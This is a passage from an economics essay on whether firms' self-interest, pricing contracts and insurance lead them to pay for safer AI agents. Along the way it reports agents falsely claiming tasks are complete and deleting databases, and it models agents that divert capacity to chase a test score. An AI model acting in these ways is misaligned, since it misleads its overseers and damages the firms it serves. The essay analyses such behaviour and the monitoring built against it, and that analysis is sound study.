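This reply applies to many ordinary failures. False reports made up more than a fifth of the episodes in the session logs, and half of the failures in longer chatbot conversations drew no clear objection. But poor detection reduces demand without eliminating it. If the dental equipment company traced only a tenth of its losses from escaped bad quotes to the agent, it would value the improvement from 80 to 90 percent at $7,000 a year instead of $29,500.

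A firm can also notice a bad agent without catching every failure. For example, it could compare complaints and refunds in two sales regions, only one of which uses the agent. Fixing visible failures may reduce hidden ones too, if a model that learns to follow the instructions people check also follows the rest. Whether it does depends on the training, and a deployer has little way to find out.

Self-interest gives the least protection against failures that are rare and severe, or that happen only when nobody is watching. A deployer could use an agent for years without seeing one.

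### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models how much safety training a market would pay for. In the model, one developer sells several competing deployers access to its AI. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies bear the costs of such accidents, including fines and reputational damage, while the developer bears none directly.

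Each unit that a deployer sells costs it:

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training behind the model, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost with minimal safety training. Training reduces the extra cost faster when β is higher. Suppose a is $10, b is $8 and β is 0.5. The cost is $18 when n is 1, $14 when n is 4 and $12 when n is 16, so each halving of the extra cost takes four times as much training. Gordon and Loeb used a function of the same form for the risk of security breaches.

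Both sides can add training. The developer's training helps every deployer but fits each one's work less well, while a deployer's own training helps only itself. If k is the number of training examples from the deployer and u the number from the developer, then:

n = k + u^ρ

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1. At 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer help a deployer as much as 100 of its own.

The developer first trains its model, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers decide whether to train the model further, and finally they compete for customers. A safer model saves deployers money, so they will agree to a higher fee. In the basic economic model, that fee is the developer's only reason to invest in safety.

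### Why deployers may invest more than their industry would like

A deployer with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Winning those customers benefits the deployer but not the industry as a whole. Tsoy finds that competition therefore generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

If five deployers sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's 0-to-1 similarity scale) and β is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each aims for about 76 percent more safety training than would be best for industry profit. But customers benefit from lower prices, and when their gains are counted too, the five deployers invest slightly too little. With ten deployers, they would invest slightly too much even after counting customers' gains.

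However, more competitors don't always make products safer. When more firms share a market, each has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training, so each aims for less training.

### Why the developer may invest too little

The developer pays for training the model but shares the benefit with its customers. If it negotiates to keep half of the gain, it has only half as much incentive to invest. Competition among deployers partly offsets this, because each will accept a higher fee to avoid being without a model that its rivals have.

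The table shows the results of Tsoy's formulas for the same five deployers, assuming a flat subscription fee, a ρ of 0.5, and no safety training by the deployers themselves.

| Developer's share of the gain | Its training, as a share of the best amount for industry profit | As a share of the best amount for the industry and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 31% |
| 50% | 113% | 54% |
| 75% | 156% | 75% |

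In this example, the developer always does less training than would be best for the industry and its customers combined. But it does less than would maximize industry profit only when its share of the gain is small. It would invest less if it charged by use instead of a flat fee.

When deployers train the model, they make up for whatever the developer leaves out. Safety doesn't suffer, but each deployer pays for training that the developer could have done once for all of them. When deployers don't train the model, safety depends on the developer alone. The second case seems closer to current practice. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), a blog post about a survey of more than 300 teams with agents in live use, reports that most teams use off-the-shelf models without further training.

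Tsoy finds that if a regulator only shifts some of the existing accident costs to the developer, the developer passes them on through higher fees, and everyone invests as much in safety as before.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, so it doesn't show whether a market would pay to prevent a disaster. It also assumes that all deployers are alike, that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business, and that extra safety training never makes an AI system less useful. Nobody has yet tested Tsoy's model against data from real firms.

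The deployers in the model also know what accidents cost them. If they noticed only a tenth of the cost that training can reduce, they would offer the developer much less for a safer model. With the numbers in the table, the developer would do about 16 percent as much training as it would if they noticed all of that cost.

### Are firms becoming more cautious?

In a July 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 75 percent of respondents whose firms had autonomous agents said their firm let some changes to live systems go ahead based on automated tests alone, or was preparing to do so within a year. By August the share had fallen to 56 percent, as Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

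Firms had reason to be careful. In an August survey, 61 percent of respondents whose firms tested AI before launch said an agent or AI feature had, in the past year, passed those tests and then failed customers.

A drop of 19 points in a month is large, but the two surveys questioned different people, all VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to take part (108 in July and 140 in August). Even if the samples had been random, chance could account for about 12 points of the difference. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases, though the share also fell within that group, from 88 to 61 percent.

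July may also have been an unusual month. In an earlier survey, reported by VentureBeat and republished by Machine Learning Times, about two-thirds of firms allowed or were preparing for such changes. If that survey covered the same kind of firms, the share fell only about 10 percentage points between then and August.

The July survey also contains evidence that failures do not make firms careful. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the results, says that firms that had had a customer-facing failure were moving faster than other firms to remove human review. The 85 percent in the title is based on a small group, since only about half of the 108 respondents reported such a failure. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* adds that trust in automated tests rose that month mainly among firms that had not had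 such a failure.

Those firms may simply use agents more than others do. A firm that gives its agents a lot of freedom will have more failures and less human review, even if the failures have made it somewhat more careful than before. Following the same firms before and after a failure would show whether they had changed.

### Why do well-governed firms shut down more agents?

Sinch, which sells customer communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries about agents that communicate with customers. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74 percent of the firms that had deployed such an agent had shut one down or rolled it back because of a "governance failure". The leading cause was exposure of customer data, named by 31 percent of these firms. Another 21 percent named false statements or a risk to the brand, and 17 percent named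 a lack of auditability, meaning they couldn't establish what had gone wrong.

These results support both sides of the argument about self-interest. Most firms did act when an agent failed, but the failures that most often prompted action were ones that customers are likely to notice and complain about.

Of the firms that described their safeguards as fully mature, 81 percent had rolled back an AI agent. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, says in *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* that these firms are "seeing failures sooner". If he is right, firms with weaker monitoring have similar problems but don't find them. This is plausible, and would mean that a low rollback rate doesn't prove an agent is good. Sinch presents it as the most likely explanation but hasn't tested it.

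The difference could also come from experience with agents. The survey question was whether a firm had ever rolled back an agent, so firms with more agents had more chances to have done so. If each agent had a one-in-five chance of a rollback, the chance of at least one would be 74 percent for a firm with six agents and 83 percent for a firm with eight. In financial services, Sinch found that firms with more mature safeguards were also further along in using agents.

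Cause and effect may also run the other way. A firm that has just shut down an agent for leaking customer data has good reason to improve its safeguards, and by the time of the survey it might call them mature. The higher rate would then be a sign that failures push firms toward safety investment.

An outside audit could help separate these explanations. Auditors could read a random sample of each firm's conversations and count the failures the firm had missed. If Morris is right, firms with mature safeguards would have missed fewer. The dates of each rollback and each new safeguard would show which came first.

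### What firms spend on safeguards

Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) reports that the largest area of firms' AI investment is trust, security and compliance. Sinch also found that 84 percent of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure, which Morris calls the "guardrail tax". At $60 an hour, half of a five-person team's time would cost $264,000 a year.

That figure is probably too high. "Safety infrastructure" could include access controls and logs that any customer-facing software needs, and Sinch, which sells communications systems, argues that those systems should provide much of it. Even if the true share were only a tenth of the team's time, the cost would be $52,800 a year, which could easily exceed the cost of the failures that a small firm records.

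Other surveys suggest that many firms lack basic safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) describes a study of 101 US leaders by the research firm HFS and QualiZeal, which sells software testing. Among firms with AI in live use, 37 percent had no named function accountable for its quality. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that 21 percent of firms couldn't stop such spending in real time. Plumb also found that many firms distrust AI vendors' permission controls and want to impose their own.

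In VentureBeat's August survey, 30 percent of respondents named human review as the reliability investment they expected to grow most over the next year. Tools for monitoring live systems drew 26 percent, automated testing 21 percent, and tests of safety and policy compliance 11 percent. Another 11 percent expected no increase. These are expectations about growth, so they don't show how much firms spend on each.

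Most of the reactions in these surveys involve containing or checking the agent:

| Kind of safety investment | What firms report |
|---|---|
| Containment | Human approval required (38%, Bain & Company); only limited or routine tasks (43%, Fortune); agents shut down or rolled back (74%, Sinch) |
| Monitoring and checking | Fastest growth expected in human review (30%), live monitoring (26%) or automated testing (21%) (Plumb) |
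| Training the model | Most teams use off-the-shelf models without further training (*Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption*) |

The serious incidents led to similar choices. Amazon required more approvals and automated checks, and Replit separated test databases from live ones.

### How much of the demand reaches model training?

The surveys can't show whether these costs push firms toward safety investment. VentureBeat's question about investment did not include a better-trained model among its answers, and deployers can usually influence training only by complaining and by choosing which model to use.

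Switching AI models is expensive because it often takes extra engineering work. In VentureBeat's October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70 percent of those replacements took at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and 36 percent took more than a month.

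Switching models would cost the dental equipment company $19,200 if the work took two engineers four weeks. A new model that raised the share of correct quotes from 80 to 90 percent would recover that cost in about eight months. But if the company traced only a tenth of its losses from escaped bad quotes to the agent, it would expect the switch to take almost three years to pay off, and would probably keep the old model. The old model's developer would then lose nothing by not improving it.

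But easier switching might not lead to more safety training. In Tsoy's extension to several developers, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they train, as long as switching has some cost. If it had none, developers would undercut each other until only one was left.

Containment and review can also give firms less reason to pay for safer models. Without review, raising the share of correct quotes from 80 to 90 percent would save the company $100 per quote. With review, it would save only $29.50, because the reviewer already catches most of the mistakes.

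Demand for reliability rises again when a model is almost good enough to work without review. Going from 90 to 99 percent reliability would save the company $26.55 per quote if it kept its reviewer, and $34.50 if it then stopped reviewing. Developers could earn a lot by reaching that level, but a deployer would need many tests to confirm that a model had reached it.

Test results suggest that developers have given reliability lower priority than ability, or have found it harder to improve. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* measures whether agents behave consistently and safely, as well as how often they get the right answer. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks and very little on open-ended ones.

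Some models have improved in ways that matter to deployers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, caused harm less often than five other models in Wang and colleagues' replications of real incidents. Customer demand may have contributed to that improvement, but so may the developer's own safety goals or general progress in training. Developers could help clarify the role of customer demand by publishing how often customer complaints lead them to change a model's training.

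## When do they push firms away from it?

The same costs can discourage safety spending when a firm counts only some of them. Its budget includes what it pays for safeguards, but nothing shows the losses they prevent. Many of the losses that still occur fall on people outside the firm.

### A safeguard that works leaves no trace

Suppose the dental equipment company requires an administrator to approve any command that would delete customer records. The approvals take $10,000 of staff time a year. Without them, there would be a 5 percent chance each year of a deletion costing $500,000. The approvals therefore prevent an average loss of $25,000 a year, well above their cost.

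The company's records show only the $10,000 and no deletions, and they would look the same if the agent would never have deleted anything. A manager could drop the approvals to see what happens, but there is an 86 percent chance that nothing would go wrong in the first three years. By then the manager would have reported a saving of $30,000. In Repenning and Sterman's case studies, people likewise get little credit for preventing failures.

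If the administrator blocked two deletions of live records last year, a log of those refusals would give the firm some evidence that the approvals are useful. Better training leaves no such log, because the agent never requests the deletion. This gives the firm another reason to prefer containment to a safer model.

A good safety record may also make people less careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people were more engaged in checking AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Staff who never see an agent's errors cause damage have less reason to look for them.

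### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the expensive part of most work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have an agent do it, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what a firm pays to have a person establish whether the result is right:

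cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to fail. An experienced reviewer can often recognize a mistake sooner, but may charge more. Cheaper computing doesn't directly reduce w, t or S.

The two costs divide tasks into four zones:

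| | People can afford to check the result | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than an agent | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As agents get cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top row. Tasks that are expensive to check end up in the runaway risk zone, where firms have a reason to use agents without checking their work.

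Checking an agent's work on a task the firm already does is no less worthwhile when the agent gets cheaper. If the cost of running the quote-writing agent fell from $2 to 2 cents, review would rise from 88 to 99.9 percent of their combined cost. Review might look more wasteful, but it would still save the company $126 per quote.

The problem is greater with work that a firm would never have paid a person to do. Suppose the company has an agent email maintenance reminders to dental practices, at 2 cents each. The average email brings in $3 of profit from parts. One email in 20 is wrong, and each wrong email costs the company $20 in complaints and the practice $60 in lost time. A correct email only repeats the manual, so the practices gain nothing from it. Reviewing an email costs $5. For simplicity, assume that review catches every mistake and that corrections are free.

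| Average result per email | No emails | Emails with review | Emails without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $0 | −$2.02 | +$1.98 |
| Dental practices | $0 | $0 | −$3.00 |
| Total | $0 | −$2.02 | −$1.02 |

The company does best by sending the emails without review, although everyone together would be better off without them. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because bad work looks like good work until it fails. They calculate the amount as:

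X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share people can verify, and τ measures how well agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks, people can verify 600 of them, and τ is 0.9. Then X, the harm, is 40. If agents do 10,000 tasks and people can still verify only 600, X rises to 940, so ten times as much work produces more than 23 times as much harm.

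In the model, a firm spends more on verification when it has to pay for more of the harm, and less when its agents are better aligned. If it pays for none of the harm, it spends as little as it can. Verification can also become more expensive over time. People learn to check work partly by doing that work themselves, so a firm that automates junior jobs may later run short of experienced reviewers. If wages stayed the same, halving reviewers' experience would double the cost of verification.

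All of this is theory, and the formula for the cost to verify is an assumption. It assigns a higher cost when it takes a long time to learn whether the work was right, even if the reviewer spends only an hour on the task, on the grounds that someone remains responsible for the outcome. That makes sense for a person who has to cover the losses, but less so for an employee who approves a quote and moves on. Still, the prediction fits the silent approvals at the company that doubled its output, and MIT Sloan writes in an article about the model that code often "ships anyway" when people can't keep up with it.

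### Does checking have to take human time?

Computers can already do some checking that used to take people months. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 1995, took months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set Claude to write a version that a computer can check. Anthropic reports that the final theorem uses 29,511 other theorems, all of which passed a recheck.

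Catalini and colleagues accept that proofs are easy to verify. But they count any check that becomes automatic, such as a software test, as part of doing the work. Their definition of verification therefore covers only the checking that still needs a person, so automation can reduce the amount of verification but can't make it cheaper. The model doesn't determine how much will remain.

Some will remain, because an automatic check tests only what someone has told it to test. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that translates economics papers into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An agent can work on a paper for many hours without help, but the researchers say it is an open question how much people should check the translation. If the agent has misstated a theorem, Lean may confirm a correct proof of the wrong claim.

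The dental equipment company has the same problem. A program can confirm that every quote adds up and that no discount exceeds 15 percent, but it can't tell whether a practice needs the more expensive drill. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical framework for human effort in AI-assisted work, automatic checks reduce the time people spend on each piece of new work, but people still have to specify what they want, so their total effort grows with the amount of new work.

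Firms can influence how much checking needs a person. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) notes that checking is sometimes difficult only because nobody has invested in the tools for it. Galois, a firm that specializes in mathematical methods for verifying software, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI now makes such verification much faster and cheaper. Galois has a commercial interest in that claim, though the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows it is plausible. These methods suit software and mathematics better than judgments about what a customer needs.

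Firms can also have one AI system check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 quotes wrong, and two reviewers each catch three-quarters of the mistakes. If the reviewers' misses are independent, only about one wrong quote gets past both. If they always miss the same mistakes, five get past, as many as with one reviewer.

The model assumes that shared blind spots make AI checking much less reliable, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Even a weak AI check can still be useful. One that cost 10 cents per quote and caught a fifth of the mistakes would cut the average cost of an unreviewed quote from $202 to $164.50. The danger is that the company replaces its human reviewer with it. The review bill would then fall from $15 per quote to 10 cents, but the average total cost would more than double, from $76 to $164.50.

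### Harm that falls on other people

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The reminder emails could cause harm of all three kinds. If the company sent 20,000, about 1,000 would be wrong and cost the practices $60,000 in total. No single practice would sue over $60. Some might not notice a problem until a machine broke down months later, and might then blame the machine.

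Competition can make this worse. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a deployer that reviews every email has higher costs than one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues present this as a risk. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

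A firm may also spend too little because others benefit from its checking. Catalini and colleagues note that one deployer's verification work produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use. In their model, each firm weighs the full cost of its effort against only the share of the harm it pays for. Suppose each extra hour of checking prevents the same amount of harm but costs a fixed amount more than the last. A firm that pays for 20 percent of the harm will then do only 20 percent as much checking as would be best for everyone.

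### Pinter's model of agents that chase a score

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices could restrain misbehaving agents. Each firm in Pinter's model gives an agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorized task that earns it a score. Pinter's example is an agent that passes performance tests without delivering the software its owner wanted. An honest failure, such as an unsuccessful attempt to fix a bug, doesn't count as diverting capacity.

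The agent cares about both the firm's profit and its own score. It chooses how much capacity to divert, b, to maximize:

m × profit(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

A is the total capacity, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. A higher ψ means the agent puts more weight on the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward from diverting more capacity falls. The agent diverts capacity until the last unit is worth as much to it in added score as it would have been in expected profit.

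Falling wages limit diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have more reason to do it. This works only if an agent values profit and anticipates how wages will change it. There is little reason to think a coding agent today responds to programmers' wages, so this effect may be weaker in practice.

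Shared risk has the opposite effect. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that hits every firm becomes more likely, for example through shared computer systems. Such a disaster destroys part of the firms' income but leaves the agents' scores intact. As it becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agents, so they divert more.

This feedback can produce two stable outcomes from the same starting conditions. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster destroys 99 percent of output:

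| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | About 3% | About 87% |
| Chance of a disaster | About 14% | About 99% |
| Expected share of profit kept | About 86% | About 2% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | About 99% | About 67% |

Agents do useful work if they expect little diversion elsewhere, but they divert too if they expect a lot, because useful work then brings them little benefit. A third outcome, at about 35 percent, is unstable because a small change in expectations would lead toward one of the other two. A single firm is too small to change the overall risk, so it ignores its effect on that risk when deciding how much AI capacity to buy.

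### Can firms buy too much verification?

Pinter also lets firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn its score without doing the work. With the same AI capacity, more verification reduces diversion but doesn't necessarily make people better off.

Each firm buys verification until the last dollar seems to bring in a dollar of benefit at current wages. When every firm does this, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion that firms paid to prevent comes back. The last dollar each firm spent was therefore worth less than the firm expected. Without shared risk, everyone would gain if all firms spent slightly less. With shared risk, verification also makes a disaster less likely, which may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

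Moving money from AI capacity to verification has a clearer benefit. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity, of which its agent diverts 6. The firm cuts its capacity to 98 and spends the savings on verification, which reduces diversion to 4. The firm still gets 94 units of useful work, but its agent diverts a third less. In Pinter's one-sector model, a small shift of this kind by all firms makes people better off, because it lowers the shared risk without reducing useful output.

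This suggests that deployers should compare verification with spending more on agents, as well as with doing nothing. A firm that pays for more agents but keeps the same reviewers is doing the opposite of the model's recommendation.

For realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models to assess a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year, and they gave 12 sets of estimates. The central values imply that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and that the chance of a disaster would be 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Shared risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points, and no set allowed a second, high-diversion outcome. The average loss from disasters would be at most about 0.24 percent of income.

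These results are reassuring only if the estimates are right. Low diversion was mostly the AI models' assumption, and none of the estimates came from measuring what agents do. The models also proposed 36 scenarios, two of which implied disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter found that values within one model's ranges could produce three outcomes again, although no model had proposed that combination.

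### Do firms fix only the failures they see?

A frequent failure is easier to justify fixing than a rare one, even if the rare one costs more on average. Suppose an agent makes a small mistake in one of every 10 tasks, which takes six minutes to correct and costs $6. Once in every 100,000 tasks, it makes a mistake that costs $100,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 60 cents per task and the large ones $1. A firm that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month will see about 100 small mistakes every month, but a large one about once every eight years.

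Testing for rare failures is also expensive. The dental equipment company needed about 140 correct quotes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 2.1 percent. By the same rule, as *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) calculates, 12 clean tests rule out only rates above about 22 percent, and a limit of 1 percent takes 299. The tests must also be independent, so 299 variations on one request don't count. At $15 per test, the cost rises quickly:

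| Failure rate the firm wants to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $4,485 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $44,925 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $449,340 |

A firm with a limited budget would therefore fix the frequent mistakes first, which could be reasonable if it can't afford to find the rare ones. It could still limit the damage from a rare failure without knowing how often it happens, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't delete.

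No study seems to have followed which agent failures firms fix and which they leave alone. The indirect evidence suggests that visibility matters more than frequency:

| Failure | Example | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible | Code that fails a test | Its share of the breakdowns in the session logs has fallen |
| Frequent and concealed | A false report that a task is complete | Its share has grown |
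| Rare and visible | A deleted database | Firms often respond after it happens, as Replit did |
| Rare and concealed | Misconduct that occurs only when nobody is watching | Little public evidence either way |

False reports make up a growing share of failures, but this is weak evidence that developers neglect them, because failures as a whole became less frequent. False reports may also be harder to prevent than other failures, so their share could grow even if developers try equally hard to prevent both.

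How firms respond to serious incidents is better evidence that they don't simply ignore rare failures. A deleted database gets attention because everyone can see the damage, and the firm can then change the agent's permissions or its own backups. But in these incidents the changes came after the damage, and they mostly limited the harm the agent could do without making it more honest.

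## Can contracts, insurance and reporting rules bring hidden costs into view?

Sellers, insurers and governments can help a firm track the cost of its agent's failures. A seller can agree to charge only for work that succeeds, an insurer can charge a yearly premium to cover rare losses, and a government can require reports of serious incidents.

### Paying for attempts or for results

Most AI companies charge by the token or by subscription, such as a monthly fee per user, so the customer pays for failed attempts too. Both kinds of pricing can reward poor work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a seller paid by the token gains when its agent is wordy or overthinks simple problems, and may also secretly use a cheaper model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that a seller paid by subscription earns the same whatever the agent does, so it has a reason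 to save money by lowering quality. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one side can cut corners because the other bears the cost and can't see it happening.

Some sellers of customer-service agents now charge by result. Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 for each successful outcome, on top of a small base plan. Intercom charges nothing if a customer asks for a human. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, changed its price in April 2026 from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation, according to a company announcement quoted by statichum.studio. For a firm with 1,000 conversations a month, 600 of them resolved, the monthly bill would have fallen from $1,000 to $300.

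| What the customer pays for | Who pays for a failed attempt | What the price can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Customer | Long answers and needless reasoning |
| Subscription | Customer | Cheaper, lower-quality work |
| Conversations | Customer | Handling many conversations, resolved or not |
| Results | Seller, if the failure is visible | Counting doubtful cases as successes |

Charging by result gives the seller a stake in reliability, but often a small one. Suppose the seller of the quote-writing agent charges $2.50 for each correct quote instead of $2 for every quote. If 80 percent are correct, 1,000 quotes bring in $2,000 either way. If 90 percent were correct, the seller would earn another $250, but the improvement would be worth $29,500 to the dental equipment company. Unless the seller also raises its price, it collects less than 1 percent of the gain.

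### What counts as resolved?

Intercom's terms for Fin count a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours counts as leaving. Intercom therefore bills for conversations that customers abandon in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but may not if the customer phones instead.

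Intercom also charges for some conversations that Fin hands to an employee. If a firm sets up a procedure in which Fin collects a customer's details and then hands over the conversation, the handoff counts as an outcome. The charge is reasonable when Fin has done useful work, but the firm also pays for the employee's time.

These definitions can let a seller profit from wrong answers. In a hypothetical month of 1,000 conversations, an agent answers 600 correctly, passes 300 to staff and gives 100 wrong answers that customers accept. At $0.99 per resolution, the seller bills $693 for 700 resolutions, including the 100 wrong answers. If the agent had passed those 100 conversations to staff too, the seller would have earned $99 less. The firm would have paid staff perhaps $10 per conversation but avoided the $0.99 fee and perhaps $50 in damage on each, saving about $4,100 in total.

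A seller that trains its agent to increase the number of billed resolutions may unintentionally teach it to give confident answers that end conversations. Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67 percent across more than 7,000 customer teams, but that rate includes customers who stopped replying, so it doesn't measure how many answers were right.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) models contracts that let a buyer pay to examine a result more closely. If inspection is cheap enough and reveals which AI model the seller used, the buyer can eliminate moral hazard. Some of these contracts leave both sides better off.

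In the invented month, the firm could check one in 20 billed resolutions. At three minutes each, the 35 checks would cost $105. A penalty of $19.80 for each wrong answer found would, on average, cancel the seller's gain from wrong answers. The penalty would have to be $1,000 to make the seller bear the full $50 of damage from each wrong answer, and few sellers would accept that for a 99-cent service.

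### Who pays for the damage?

A refund doesn't cover the harm an agent causes, and software contracts commonly cap what the seller owes for it. The cap is often the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and many contracts exclude lost profits altogether. If a firm pays $12,000 a year for an agent that causes $100,000 of damage, a cap of one year's fees leaves the firm with at least $88,000 of the loss. Under that cap, the seller owes no more for a $1 million accident than for a $12,000 one, so its incentive to prevent damage ends at the cap.

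Liability caps have a reasonable purpose. The seller can't see how each customer uses the agent, and unlimited liability on a $12,000 contract could bankrupt the seller. Without a cap, the seller would have to charge much more, even to customers who use the agent only for harmless tasks.

Some sellers offer performance guarantees. According to CallSphere, which sells competing agents, Intercom backs its Fin agent with a $1 million guarantee for qualifying large customers, tied to a resolution rate of 65 percent. A guarantee based on that rate protects customers if the agent passes too many conversations to staff, but does little for them if it gives wrong answers that people believe.

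Result-based bills can therefore show how often an agent visibly fails, while token-based bills can't. The cost of the customer's own checking and rework stays in its payroll, as does most of the damage from failures that escape detection. A liability claim would put a figure on some of that damage, but nobody files one for a loss as small as a morning of a clerk's time.

### Turning a rare loss into a yearly bill

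Insurance can help with losses too rare to show up in a firm's own records. The dental equipment company spends $10,000 a year on approvals for deleting customer records, and its books show no benefit from them. Say the approvals cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 deletion from 5 percent to 1 percent, and an insurer charges the expected loss plus 30 percent:

| | Without approvals | With approvals |
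|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Premium | $32,500 | $6,500 |
| Cost of approvals | $0 | $10,000 |
| **Total the manager sees** | **$32,500** | **$16,500** |

The manager no longer has to wait for a disaster to find out whether the approvals are worthwhile, because they save $16,000 every year.

This works only if the premium depends on the approvals. If the company paid $32,500 either way, it could drop the approvals, save $10,000 and leave the insurer with the extra risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers try to prevent this moral hazard. They make customers pay part of each loss, set premiums by individual risk, monitor behavior, require safety practices and refuse claims from customers who violate the policy's terms. Insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages.

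Critics cited by Trout point to some insurers that set prices too low to win customers, and others that encouraged firms to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers have been moving toward excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The definition quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers systems that create text or code, so it would include most agents. A defense lawyer says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these forms.

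The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Most of the agent failures described so far caused none of these. A bad quote costs the dental equipment company money but injures no one, so a general liability policy would probably not cover the loss even without the exclusion.

Other policies matter more for agents. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI, such as a failure at a logistics platform that disrupts a supply chain. Cyber and professional error policies have often covered AI without mentioning it. Fenwick, another law firm, observes that insurers are now adding explicit terms about AI, more often to exclude it than to include it.

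A few insurance policies explicitly cover AI. One insurer that has offered AI liability coverage since April 2025 raised its limit to $25 million per organization in January 2026, according to Insure Your Agent, a website about insurance for AI agents. The higher limit is weak evidence about the market because it doesn't show how many firms buy the policy or which claims it pays.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* attributes the exclusions to a lack of loss history for setting prices. Hidden costs make that problem worse, because if an agent deletes a database and the firm records it as a staff error, insurers can't learn how often this happens. Claims under the new policies could gradually supply the missing data, but only for losses that firms recognize as caused by AI.

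Even good coverage would miss routine repairs, because a deductible leaves the first part of each loss to the firm. With a $10,000 deductible, a programmer's 2,200 corrections a year, at $3 each, would produce no claim. Because these corrections are predictable, an insurer would charge the expected $6,600 plus its own expenses to cover them, and the firm would do better to pay for them itself.

### When insurance could make AI developers safer

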